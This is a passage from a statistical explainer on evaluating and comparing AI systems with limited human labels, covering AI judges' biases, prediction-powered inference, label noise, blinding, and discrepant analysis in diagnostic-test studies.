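The evaluator can also test the agreed answers before paying for labels, by showing the models documents that contradict their shared answer and asking again. In *Unanimously Wrong*, this changed 14% to 27% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, but only 3% to 6% of right ones. Merely telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers.

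If this worked equally well on the example, with 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones changing, it would flag about 90 agreed items, 27 of them wrong. Labeling all 90 would find nearly four times as many shared errors as labeling 90 agreed items at random, which would help a developer who wants to fix them. But the other 109 shared errors would be among the 1,610 unflagged items, so the evaluator would still need to label a random sample of those to estimate accuracy. Treating flagged and unflagged items as separate groups would reduce the number of audit labels needed by only about 7%.

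## Can an AI judge settle the disagreements?

A judge model is an AI model that decides which output is right in place of a person. It could judge all 300 disagreements for much less than an expert would charge. But it will make mistakes, and each mistake on a disagreement changes the measured gap between the two systems. If it wrongly rules against one system more often than the other, it can pick the wrong winner.

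### What the judge's errors do to the gap

Leave out, for now, the 60 disagreements on which both systems are wrong. On the other 240, the judge has to pick the output that is right. A wrong pick turns a +1 into a −1 or the reverse, so each mistake moves the sum by 2. Let *e*ᴬ be the judge's error rate on the items that only A gets right, and *e*ᴮ its error rate on those that only B gets right. On average,

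judged gap = (150 × (1 − 2*e*ᴬ) − 90 × (1 − 2*e*ᴮ)) / 2,000

A judge that errs 10% of the time against either system multiplies both terms by 0.8, which shrinks A's lead from 3 points to 2.4. Any equal error rate below 50% shrinks the lead without reversing it.

Suppose the judge errs 40% of the time when A alone is right and 5% of the time when B alone is right. The sum becomes 150 × 0.2 − 90 × 0.9, or −51, and B appears to lead by about 2.6 points, even though the judge is still right on 73% of the items. A significance test would not reveal the error. The judge awards roughly 95 items to A and 145 to B, and McNemar's test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.001. Adding more questions would make the wrong result look even more certain.

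A judge can be 87.5% accurate on the 240 items and still turn A's lead into a tie, if its 30 mistakes are all on items that A alone gets right. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a more general version of this result for judges that grade each system separately. A judge that agrees with the true scores 90% of the time can overstate or understate a system's accuracy by up to 10 points, so it is certain to rank two systems correctly only if they are more than 20 points apart. To be certain of ranking them correctly when the gap is 3 points, the judge would have to agree with the true scores more than 98.5% of the time.

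A judge's published accuracy is also the wrong figure to rely on, because it usually includes many items on which the two systems would do equally well. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that when a judge's errors depend only on the task and on whether the output is right, they distort the measured gap between the two systems only on tasks that one system solves and the other doesn't. If those tasks are harder to judge than the rest, the measured gap shrinks by more than the judge's overall accuracy would suggest.

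The 60 items left out should add nothing to the gap between the systems, but a judge that must name a winner scores each one +1 or −1. If it always picked the same system, these items would shift the gap by 3 points, as much as A's lead. The instructions should therefore allow the judge to reject both outputs.

### Which systems judges favour

Unequal errors are common, partly because models share mistakes. Kim and colleagues graded models using the answers of another model, the judge, as the answer key. This inflated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company or family, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers were marked wrong on questions the judge got wrong.

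Such a judge can reverse a ranking completely. Suppose it is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and two better systems get all of those right too. On the other 20%, the first system is right half the time and the second a quarter of the time, so their true accuracies are 90% and 85%. Every right answer on that 20% contradicts the judge, so it scores them at 90% and 95%. Dorner and colleagues proved that the ranking always reverses on yes-or-no questions when the systems are right wherever the judge is. Real models don't fit that condition exactly. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU correctly, and when it graded the ten leading models of mid-2024 on that exam, their order was badly scrambled but not reversed.

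Choosing a judge from another company doesn't remove the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. They measured each model's similarity to each judge separately, on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

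Those judges are old, but Li found that recent ones also make unequal errors on the systems being compared. Three judges, GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, read code changes by 35 versions of a coding agent and predicted whether each change would fix the problem. Tests had shown which changes did. Li compared 20 pairs of related versions, such as an agent before and after a model upgrade. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, someone relying only on the judge's verdicts would have concluded that one version improved on the other, though the test results couldn't establish that.

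The judges' rankings of all 35 agents correlated with the true ranking at 0.71 to 0.79, so the judges could often tell a good agent from a poor one. But they were unreliable when two agents performed similarly, which is when an evaluator most needs labels.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. Li's judges accepted more failed code changes from more capable agents, which favours the stronger system, while the judges in Kim and colleagues' experiment put stronger systems at a disadvantage. A plausible reason is that Li's judges read the work itself, and a capable agent's failures look more convincing. In another of Li's tests, on customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that doesn't affect the official score. That discrepancy is partly about what counts as success, so more accurate judging wouldn't resolve it.

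### Correcting the judge with human labels

An evaluator can still use a biased judge by measuring its error. The judge rules on all 300 disagreements, and people label a random sample of them. As before, *z* is an item's true contribution to the gap. If *j* is the contribution according to the judge, then

estimated gap = 0.15 × (average of *j* over all 300 + average of *z* − *j* over the labeled items)

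Suppose the judge that errs 40% of the time against A and 5% against B splits the 60 both-wrong items evenly. Its verdicts then average −0.17 over the 300 disagreements. In a typical labeled sample, the true contributions average 0.2 and the judge's verdicts average −0.17, so the measured error is 0.37. Adding this back gives 0.2, and multiplying by the disagreement rate gives A a 3-point lead. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, because people label a random sample, and the judge's average error on that sample equals, in expectation, its average error on all 300.

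This is known as prediction-powered inference. Statisticians call *j* a control variate, a quantity that moves with the one of interest and whose average is already known. The evaluator can also choose how far to rely on the judge, with a weight λ:

estimated gap = 0.15 × (average of *z* over the labeled items − λ × (average of *j* over the labeled items − average of *j* over all 300))

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the first formula. If the labeled sample happens to contain too many items that the judge awards to A, it probably also contains too many that A really wins, and the last term corrects part of that sampling error. The table applies this method to 100 human labels. Every judge in the table splits the both-wrong items evenly.

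| Judge | Gap from the judge alone | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, λ = ½ | Labels that match 100 without a judge, λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.1 points (λ = 0) | 100 |
| Errs 10% against either system | A leads by 2.4 points | 0.9 points | 0.8 points | 62 |
| Errs 40% against A, 5% against B | B leads by 2.6 points | 1.2 points | 0.9 points | 85 |
| Tosses a coin | Tie | 1.6 points | 1.2 points | 120 |

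An AI judge that picks the wrong winner can still reduce the number of labels needed by 15%, because its verdicts are related to the truth. But giving those verdicts full weight makes the estimate worse than using no judge.

The weight λ that minimises the variance is the covariance of *z* and *j* divided by the variance of *j*. An evaluator can estimate it from the labeled items, but this introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. With few labels, fixing λ at ½ in advance is simpler and keeps the estimate unbiased. In the two middle rows, a weight of ½ gives the same standard error as the best weight, to one decimal place.

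The correction for a judge's errors has to come from labels on the outputs being compared. Li tested reusing an earlier correction by adjusting each new agent's score with the error rates the judge had shown on the previous version. The average error of the comparison rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

### When the judge saves labels

With the best weight, using the judge's verdicts multiplies the variance from sampling by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. If the pool is large, the number of labels needed falls in the same proportion. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of labels by a quarter, and a correlation of 0.71 reduces it by half.

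High accuracy doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If A were the judge and always picked its own answer, it would be right on 150 of the 240 discordant pairs, or 62.5%. But its verdict would be the same on every pair, so the evaluator couldn't use it to identify where B is right.

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much a judge can help measure one system's accuracy. If the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts are no more accurate than the system's own answers, an unbiased method can at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision, however many verdicts the judge supplies. For example, if a system answers correctly 90% of the time and the judge grades 90% of those answers correctly, the judge makes as many mistakes as the system, and its mistakes can hide the system's errors. In their experiments, the judge saved less than half the labels except when leading models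 of the time judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its right-or-wrong verdicts helped a little.

The limit is less strict for picking a winner. A is right on only 62.5% of the discordant pairs, so the condition no longer holds for a judge that is right more often than that. But such a judge may be hard to find when A and B are among the best systems available, because either A or B got each of these items wrong. It should be easier to find for tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it, an exception that Dorner and colleagues also make.

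Recent results are discouraging. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues had each of eight models judge the other seven's answers to MMLU-Pro questions. They then calculated whether calibrating the judge would take fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly. It did for only 6 of the 56 pairs, and for none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark whose questions include images. The largest saving, about 31% of the labels, came from GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but relying on it would have taken four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often as Claude Sonnet 5.

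I think these figures are too pessimistic for the method described here. Choi and colleagues' correction divides by the difference between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. That difference is small for a weak judge, which makes the result noisy. The evaluator can instead largely ignore a weak judge by giving its verdicts little weight. But their calculation also assumes unlimited free verdicts and a ready supply of answers already known to be right or wrong, and both assumptions favor the judge.

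Li's figures are more relevant because they concern the gap between two systems. With 80 labeled tasks, adding the judge made the interval only 5% narrower, about the same gain as labeling 10% more tasks. Two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the difference between them leaves less for a judge to predict than one version's success rate does. Li sampled from the whole pool, and a judge might help more or less on disagreements alone.

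Running a judge usually costs little compared with expert labels, so even a 10% saving may be worthwhile. A judge can't reduce the error from having only 2,000 questions. In the example, the judge with equal 10% error rates lowers the standard error for new questions from 1.3 points to 1.1. If the budget covers all 300 disagreements, people can label them all and the judge adds nothing.

### Checking the verdicts that are most likely to be wrong

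The human labels don't have to come from a uniform sample. In July 2026, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combined this correction with LURE, the weighted estimator from active testing, in a method called prediction-powered active testing. For the gap between A and B, the evaluator would replace each item's contribution *z* with

*z* − λ × (*j* − average of *j* over all 300)

and apply LURE's weights to the result. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The best items to label are now those for which this adjusted number is likely to be far from zero, which mostly means those on which the judge may be wrong.

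That makes active selection more useful for comparing two systems. Without a judge, a realistic surrogate saved less than one label in 100 in the example. Now suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong on 2% of the half it is confident about and 30% of the other half. With λ at 1, the best plan labels an uncertain item between three and four times as often as one the judge is confident about, which lowers the variance by about a quarter compared with labeling at random and using the same judge. This works only if the judge's confidence is informative, because its confident mistakes are rarely sampled and carry large weights.

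Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the method on single models that predict numbers or classify images. It generally had a lower median error than LURE, random selection and the method that fills in missing losses with a surrogate. It also beat random selection on image data where LURE alone did worse than random selection, because subtracting a good prediction leaves a smaller remainder for a bad sampling plan to magnify. At full weight on one image dataset, though, it was no better than random selection. Its confidence intervals reached their target coverage, often with far fewer labels than the alternatives needed. Nobody has yet shown how well it estimates the gap between two language models.

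### When people make mistakes too

The calculations so far assume that human labels are correct, but the formula for the judge's errors also applies to people. Graders who are right 90% of the time for both systems would shrink A's measured lead to 2.4 points on average. This again leaves out the items both systems got wrong.

The usual remedy is to have several people label each item and take the majority label. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, for comparing two systems on yes-or-no questions with a large enough budget, labeling many items once identifies the better system more often than labeling fewer items several times. They also checked almost five billion combinations of accuracies and sample sizes by computer and found no meaningful exception.

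This is because a majority vote of three increases the average measured gap by at most half, while labeling three times as many items reduces the standard error by a factor of 1.73. The next table shows the difference for graders who are right 90% of the time and err independently, counting only labels on discordant pairs.

| Plan | Labels | Measured lead | Standard error for new questions | Lead ÷ standard error |
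|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 questions, one label per pair | 240 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points | 3.1 |
| 2,000 questions, three labels per pair | 720 | 2.8 points | 0.8 points | 3.7 |
| 6,000 questions, one label per pair | 720 | 2.4 points | 0.4 points | 5.4 |

The theorem assumes that the evaluator can always find another item to label, at no cost beyond the label. Once every disagreement in the example has a label, only the 1,700 agreed items are left, and labeling them can't change the gap. To find more disagreements, the evaluator has to run both systems on new questions, which will yield about 15 disagreements per 100. If new questions and outputs are cheap, that is the better use of the money, as the last row shows. Dorner and Hardt make an exception for cases where unlabeled data are costly, and long agent runs or tasks that experts have to write would qualify.

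A second label is also the right choice if only this pool matters, as with the published driving test. Label errors then cause all the remaining uncertainty. Going from one label to three cuts the standard error from about 0.5 points to 0.3 and brings the measured lead closer to the true 3 points. Labeling every pair three times takes 720 labels, but about 520 give the same majorities if a third person labels only the pairs on which the first two people differ. Label errors shrink the measured lead, and adding questions never corrects this, so an evaluator who cares about the size of the lead needs some repeated labels even if the results must apply beyond this pool.

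The theorem also assumes that labels are at least as accurate on items only the better system gets right as on items only the worse system gets right. This assumption fails if, for example, the worse system learned from labels with the same errors. If graders erred as the lopsided judge does, 40% of the time against A and 5% against B, adding questions would only make B, the worse system, more likely to win. Repeated labels could help, because a majority of graders is right more often than one grader if their mistakes are independent. But A would need 17 graders per item to come out slightly ahead. Asking one AI judge 17 times would not replace them, because it may repeat the same mistake each time.

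### Hiding which system produced which output

Preventing unequal errors takes much less work, and the simplest way is to keep adjudicators from knowing which system produced each output. Suppose a grader can't decide on a tenth of the discordant pairs, 15 that A gets right and 9 that B gets right. A grader who knows the names and prefers A may decide all 24 in its favour, which raises A's lead to 3.9 points. One who prefers B would cut it to 1.5. A grader who doesn't know the names can only guess, and A's lead will average 2.7 points. Hiding the names doesn't make the guesses more accurate, but it stops them from favouring either system.

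When a question has one right answer, the expert can write it down without seeing either output. Otherwise, the evaluator should remove the systems' names and shuffle the order separately for each item, because a grader will soon recognise a system that is always on the left. Formatting can also reveal which system produced an output, so it helps to put both outputs in the same layout unless layout is part of the task.

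Shuffling also matters for AI judges. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that they are influenced by the order of the options and prefer longer outputs and outputs with lists, whatever their quality. Running each comparison in both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie cancels a simple preference for one position. Removing names reduces bias less in an AI judge than in a person. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the judges supplied only their own answers and never saw the other models' names or outputs, but they still favoured related models.

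## What goes wrong when disagreements are used to correct the reference answers?

A benchmark's reference answers, which its makers recorded as correct, can be wrong too. Evaluators often suspect a reference answer when a good system contradicts it, and sometimes they are right, as with the flawed MMLU-Pro questions that Bradley found. But an evaluator who rechecks reference answers only where a system disagrees with them will tend to overestimate that system's accuracy.

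When an expert rechecks only the reference answers that A contradicts, A's score can rise but not fall. The recheck may show that A was right, but A could lose credit only on items where it matches a faulty reference answer, and the expert never sees those. When A and B are compared, an expert also sees only the items in dispute, but an independent label decides between the two answers, so either system can lose.

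### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an established one and retest only the people whose results conflict, using a third test called the resolver. Where the resolver agrees with the new test, they overwrite the established test's result. They then recalculate the new test's sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative). *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) traces the practice to at least 1984 and the first published concerns about it to 1996.

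The FDA's 2007 guidance works through an example with 220 people.

| | Old test positive | Old test negative |
|---|---|---|
| **New test positive** | 40 | 5 |
| **New test negative** | 4 | 171 |

If the old test were always right, the new test's sensitivity would be 40/44, or 90.9%, and its specificity 171/176, or 97.2%. The researchers retest the nine people with conflicting results, using the best available method as the resolver. Its results match the new test's for all five people in the top right cell and three of the four in the bottom left. Overwriting the old results changes the four counts to 45, 0, 1 and 174. The new test's sensitivity is now 45/46, or 97.8%, and its specificity is 100%.

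These revisions can only help the new test. The only possible moves are from the top right cell to the top left, which turns a false alarm into a detected infection, and from the bottom left to the bottom right, which turns a missed infection into a correct negative. Each move raises both sensitivity and specificity, or leaves one of them at 100%. People could move the other way only if the researchers also retested those on whom the two tests agree.

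This argument holds however accurate the resolver is. As the FDA points out, even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement, because about half of them would be decided in the new test's favor. The table shows the effect on the example.

| How the researchers decide who is infected | Sensitivity of the new test | Specificity of the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 90.9% | 97.2% |
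| Old test, with a coin toss for the nine conflicts | About 95.5% | About 98.6% |
| Old test, with the best method for the nine conflicts | 97.8% | 100% |
| Best method for all 220 people | 86.3% | 99.4% |

The last row shows the true results in this example. The two tests agree on 211 people and are both wrong about seven of them. They miss the same six infections and raise the same false alarm. Retesting only the people they disagree on can't reveal these errors, so the new test appears to miss one infection when it misses seven.

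The nine retests do give the right accuracy gap. The new test was right on eight of the nine people and the old test on one. That is a difference of 7/220, or 3.2 percentage points, which matches their true accuracies of 96.4% and 93.2%. The error comes from also using the nine retests to rewrite the old test's results and then treating those rewritten results as the truth.

### A few missed infections can matter a lot

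Alonzo and Pepe reanalysed a study that tested 324 people for chlamydia at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test was an immunoassay and the old one was cell culture. Where they disagreed, the study used PCR, which detects the microbe's DNA, to decide the result. The new test found 20 of the 23 infections identified by culture, a sensitivity of 87.0%. Resolving the ten disagreements with PCR raised this to 24 of 26, or 92.3%.

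PCR results were also available for the 294 people who were negative on both culture and the new test, and two of them were PCR-positive. With those two infections included, the new test detected 24 of 28, a sensitivity of 85.7%, which is below the original figure. Alonzo and Pepe prefer to count a person as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, whatever the new test shows. That adds one more missed infection and lowers the sensitivity to 82.8%.

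The two extra infections are only 0.7% of the 294 people. If there had been nine, or about 3%, the sensitivity by Alonzo and Pepe's standard would have been 66.7%. Specificity barely depends on this group and would still have been 98% if half of the 294 had been positive. When a disease is rare, people who test negative on both tests far outnumber the infected, so even a low error rate among them can mean that a large share of all infections is missed.

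### The case for resolving conflicts

Defenders of discrepant analysis have good reason to distrust the old test. Culture, the old test for chlamydia, misses some infections. If conflicts are left unresolved, a more sensitive test that correctly detects those infections is charged with false positives. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical example in which errors in the old test make a sensitivity of 98% look like 67.1%.

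The revised figures can also be closer to the truth than the original ones. In the FDA's example, the revised specificity is 0.6 points too high, while the original was 2.2 points too low. Hawkins and colleagues give an invented example with 3,000 specimens, in which the new test's sensitivity is 90% when measured against the old test, but its true sensitivity is 95.6%. Retesting all the conflicts with a perfect resolver would give 98.6%, which is too high but has only about half the error. Alonzo and Pepe cite work showing that resolving conflicts sometimes leaves a smaller bias than relying on culture.

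These examples show that the original figures may be inaccurate, but they don't show that the revised ones are reliable. In the FDA's example, the original sensitivity was 4.6 points too high, and the revised one was 11.5 points too high. Researchers can't tell whether revision has made their figures more accurate without checking some of the cases where the new test and the reference agree. Revision will favour the new test even if that test is no good, and the people doing the study often want it to succeed.

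Hawkins and colleagues conclude that neither figure is always less biased and that a sound study must also retest some of the agreed specimens. In their example, they retest 200 random specimens from each cell of the two-by-two table and weight the results by cell size. These 800 retests estimate sensitivity about as precisely as retesting 1,450 specimens chosen at random.

### A resolver that works like the new test

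Resolving conflicts causes more bias if the resolver tends to make the same errors as the new test. In the FDA's example, a resolver that always repeated the new test's result would count the new test as correct in all nine conflicts, raising its sensitivity and specificity to 100%. This would also distort the comparison between the two tests by increasing the new test's lead from 3.2 to 4.1 points. Alonzo and Pepe single out such shared errors as a particular concern.

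*Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* (Freeman, Tsertsvadze and colleagues, 2017) reviews ten studies of tests that look for many gut infections at once by amplifying DNA or RNA. Four of the studies retested conflicting results, and all four used PCR, which also amplifies genetic material. PCR can detect traces of dead microbes that aren't making the patient ill. If the new test reacts to such traces, retesting with PCR will probably detect them too and confirm an infection that the patient doesn't have.

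*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* (2009) used another test that detects several microbes at once to resolve disagreements. For one of the two bacteria, the retests raised the new test's sensitivity from 91% to 100% and its specificity from 96% to 100%. This comparison included fewer than 60 specimens, and only three had conflicting results. A perfect score reached this way gives little information about how often both tests miss an infection.

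### What the FDA recommends

The FDA prefers that researchers use the best available method on everyone. If that is impractical, they can use it on a random sample of all participants, or on everyone with conflicting results plus a random sample of the rest. They then have to adjust their estimates, because the usual formulas would give biased ones.

Suppose the researchers in the FDA's example retest all nine conflicts, all 40 people who were positive on both tests, and a random third of the 171 who were negative on both. These 57 people would include, on average, two of the six missed infections. The researchers count each infection found in this group three times, so two infections give an estimate of six missed infections and the correct sensitivity of 44/51, or 86.3%.

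A single sample could easily be less accurate. The estimate would be 97.8% if the 57 people included none of the missed infections, which has about an 8% chance of happening, and 77.2% if they included four. The FDA therefore tells researchers to retest enough people to make the estimate reasonably precise.

Sampling the agreed results doesn't correct a bad resolver's errors. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect standard. It reports that researchers generally advise against discrepant analysis because of its bias, and that it is still unclear whether the versions that also sample agreed results remove enough of that bias. Those versions work in large samples if the resolver is perfect and the weights are correct, but with an imperfect resolver they measure how well the new test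 matches the resolver.

If no trustworthy method exists, the FDA recommends publishing the original two-by-two table and describing the results as agreement instead of sensitivity and specificity. Freeman and colleagues reported agreement in both directions. The gut panel that most of the studies used detected 93% of the infections found by standard methods, while standard methods detected only 68% of those found by the panel. The panel gives more positive results, but these figures can't show how many of the extra positives are real.

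### Discrepant analysis in 2026

Researchers still publish revised figures. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (Farnsworth, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on spinal fluid from patients at 13 sites in four countries. Some of the researchers work for the panel's manufacturer. The new panel detected 222 of the 260 infections found by the comparison tests, or 85.4%. It missed the other 38 and gave 24 positive results where the comparison tests found no infection.

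The researchers then retested only these 62 conflicting cases. They reclassified 27 of the 38 misses as correct negatives and one of the 24 extra positives as a real infection, which raised the detection rate to 95.3%. Tossing a coin for each conflict would have raised it to about 92.5%. The retests may well have identified real errors in the comparison tests, but most of the improvement would have happened even if the retest results had been random.

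Some of the reclassified misses are also doubtful. In five of the 27, another test from the patient's routine care had been positive, but the resolver was negative and the researchers counted the new panel as right. One of the five was positive for cryptococcal antigen, and Farnsworth and colleagues themselves say antigen testing is the preferred way to diagnose cryptococcal infection.

They do report the original 85.4% as their main result, so readers can ignore the revision. But they also cite the revised figure as support for the panel's reliability, and the FDA advises against calculating even agreement from revised results. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) handles conflicting results better. Its researchers investigated them and published their findings, but left the performance figures unchanged.

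### Correcting the labels of AI datasets

AI researchers face the same temptation when they clean up a dataset. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo revised labels for short texts in 11 languages. The labels record what a text reveals about its speaker, such as whether they are a child, a parent or a vegetarian. The original collection had about 195,000 texts, too many to relabel, so the researchers ran a language model on part of the collection and looked for conflicts between the model's predictions and the recorded labels. They then relabeled a sample with about two conflicts for every agreement.

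The process had several safeguards. Some of the relabeled items were agreements, and annotators made their own judgment before seeing any model output. A senior expert then reviewed a random selection of the new labels and selected cases where the annotator and a model still disagreed. Every label is yes or no, so changing the label in one of those selected cases always makes it match the model. The researchers limited how often this happened by keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

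The relabeling found real errors. On the relabeled texts, the original annotators had often caught only about half of the cases in which an attribute applied. That figure probably understates the quality of the original labels, because the sample contains so many disagreements. But a model may have overlooked some of the same cases as the annotators. Its answers would then match the original labels, so those texts were less likely to be relabeled.

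Gao and colleagues then tested four newer models. On the relabeled texts, the best F1 score for recognising a child speaker was 0.44. On a larger test set that combined the new labels with original labels for the remaining texts, scores for the same attribute rose above 0.7. Much of this rise is expected, because the relabeled texts were chosen to be hard. But the combined labels have the same flaw as a revised table in medicine. If the original annotators and a model both failed to notice that a speaker was a child, the model's wrong "no" is counted as correct.

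Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using a model in this way could bias the labels towards its own judgments. They describe the relabeled texts as a difficult benchmark, not an unbiased sample. Because these texts include some agreements, an evaluator who knew the sampling rates could weight the results to estimate how often the original labels are wrong.

Deleting suspect items has a similar effect to correcting them. Berrada and colleagues removed the 136 film reviews that had disrupted their active testing. About a third of the recorded labels on those reviews were right, so this also removed about 45 of the model's real errors. That was reasonable for finding out why their method had failed, but it would inflate the model's score on a benchmark.

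### How to recheck an answer key fairly

Suppose the answer key is wrong on 104 of the 2,000 questions that A and B answered. On 50 of these, both systems are right but are marked wrong. On 15, only A is right, and the key matches B's wrong answer. On nine, only B is right, and the key matches A's wrong answer. On the other 30, both systems give the same wrong answer as the key. The table shows how the scores depend on which reference answers an expert rechecks.

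| Reference answers rechecked | Labels | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 84.4% | 82.0% | 2.4 points |
| Those that A contradicts | 312 | 87.7% | 83.8% | 3.9 points |
| Those that B contradicts | 360 | 86.5% | 85.0% | 1.5 points |
| Those on which A and B differ | 300 | 84.7% | 81.7% | 3.0 points |
| Those that either system contradicts | 456 | 87.2% | 84.2% | 3.0 points |
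| All | 2,000 | 85.7% | 82.7% | 3.0 points |

A developer who rechecks only the questions their own system missed gains an unfair advantage, even if every correction is right. A's lead of 2.4 points grows to 3.9 if A's developer does this, and shrinks to 1.5 if B's developer does. This can happen without dishonesty, since people naturally look into their own system's failures first.

To measure the lead, the evaluator should label all 300 questions on which A and B differ, regardless of what the key says. This recheck needs the fewest labels of those in the table and gives exactly the right lead. It leaves both systems' scores a point too low, because both are still marked wrong on the 50 questions where they are right and the key is wrong.

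After the evaluator rechecks every question that either system missed, both scores are 1.5 points too high, because both systems match a wrong key on 30 of the 1,544 questions that nobody has rechecked. As with other shared errors, the evaluator can estimate the number of these errors by auditing a random sample. A sample of 200 of the 1,544 questions would typically include about four such errors, which would lower both scores by about 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.7. Together with the 456 rechecks, this takes 656 labels, about a third of the number needed to recheck the whole key.

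The sample should be larger if the key is likely to share the systems' mistakes. That could happen if a language model helped write the key, or if the systems were trained on the benchmark's faulty answers.

The experts should not see the systems' outputs or the key, and the evaluator should mix the audit sample with the disputed questions so that being asked about a question doesn't suggest that the key is wrong. A judge model related to A or B would be a poor substitute for the experts because it may share that system's errors, just as PCR is a poor way to resolve disagreements involving another DNA-based test.

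After any correction, the evaluator should rescore every system with the same key and publish the original scores alongside the new ones. A later system might correctly answer some of the 30 questions that A and B both got wrong, but the corrected key would still mark it wrong because it contains the faulty answers that A and B matched. If the later system's developers then have those questions rechecked, A and B must lose the credit they received for them.

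## Does the method still save labels with more than two systems?

The method still saves labels, but fewer as systems are added, because the evaluator can skip an item only if all the systems give the same answer. How much the saving shrinks depends on how similar the systems are and on what the evaluator wants to know about them.

### How the set to check grows

Suppose each question has a common answer, and each system gives a different answer on 5% of questions, independently of the others. All *k* systems then give the common answer on a share of 0.95ᵏ of the pool. The evaluator has to check the rest, which is about 10% of the pool for two systems, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

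Real systems tend to have trouble with the same questions, which slows the growth of the set to check. If all the departures fall on the hardest fifth of the pool, and each system departs on a quarter of those questions, each system still departs on 5% of questions overall. But the set to check cannot exceed 20% of the pool, however many systems are compared.

| Systems | To check if departures are independent | To check if departures fall on the hardest fifth |
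|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 18.9% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 19.9% |

When a question has one right answer, a single label is also enough to grade every system. In a pool of 2,000 items, ten independent systems produce about 803 to check, and those labels are enough to measure the gaps between all 45 pairs of systems. Comparing a single pair would take 195 labels.

### Gaps, rankings and winners

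Measuring the gap between every pair of systems takes the most labels. Labeling all 803 items gives every gap exactly for this pool. A random sample of the 803 gives an unbiased estimate of every gap if the evaluator multiplies each gap measured in the sample by 803/2,000, rather than by that pair's own disagreement rate. This takes about 60% fewer labels than sampling the whole pool for the same precision, because all ten systems agree on 60% of the pool. With twenty independent systems, the reduction falls to 36%.

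The precision for any one pair is still modest. Of 300 labels drawn from the 803 items, only about 73 fall on items where a given pair disagrees. If the two systems are about equally good and one of them is right whenever they disagree, the standard error of their gap is about 0.9 points for this pool, compared with 1.7 for a random sample of 300 from the whole pool.

A ranking needs only the order of the systems, so a few labels can separate two that are far apart, and most of the labels can go to systems that are close together. Finding the best system can take even fewer labels, since the order of the others doesn't matter. A system can certainly be ruled out once it trails the leader by more items than the two have unlabeled disagreements. If seven of the ten systems are ruled out, the other three disagree on only about 285 items, some of which already have labels.

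### Sampling for every pair at once

Sawade and colleagues extended their two-system method to more systems by taking the best sampling distribution for each pair and averaging them. They call this a heuristic, because nobody has shown that the average is the best distribution for the whole group.

If every pair of systems disagrees equally often and the evaluator samples each pair's disagreements uniformly, an item's chance of selection is proportional to the number of pairs that disagree on it. With ten systems, nine pairs disagree when one system dissents and 25 when the systems divide five against five, so an evenly divided item is nearly three times as likely to be chosen. Importance weights correct for this, and every disagreement has some chance of selection, so the method estimates every gap without bias, apart from the small bias of the self-normalised average that Sawade and colleagues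 use.

With 13 object-recognition models, the method needed about 70% fewer labels than random sampling to pick the best model just as often. With five regression models, it saved 60% to 85% of the labels.

### Methods that look only for the winner

Other methods give up on measuring gaps. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, describe one called Model Selector, which needs nothing but the models' answers:

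1. Give every model the same probability of being the best.
2. For each unlabeled item, consider every answer that might turn out to be right, and calculate how uncertain the choice of best model would then be.
3. Label the item that is expected to leave the least uncertainty.
4. Multiply the probability of each model that got the item right by 1 − ε and that of every other model by ε, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
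5. Repeat until the budget runs out, and return the model with the highest accuracy on the labeled items.

The number ε is an assumed error rate for the best model. When ε is 0.1, each label multiplies the odds favoring a model that got it right over one that got it wrong by nine. Okanovic and colleagues found that this gives each label too much weight and that larger values often work better. They choose ε before collecting any labels by running the procedure on substitute labels based on the models' votes.

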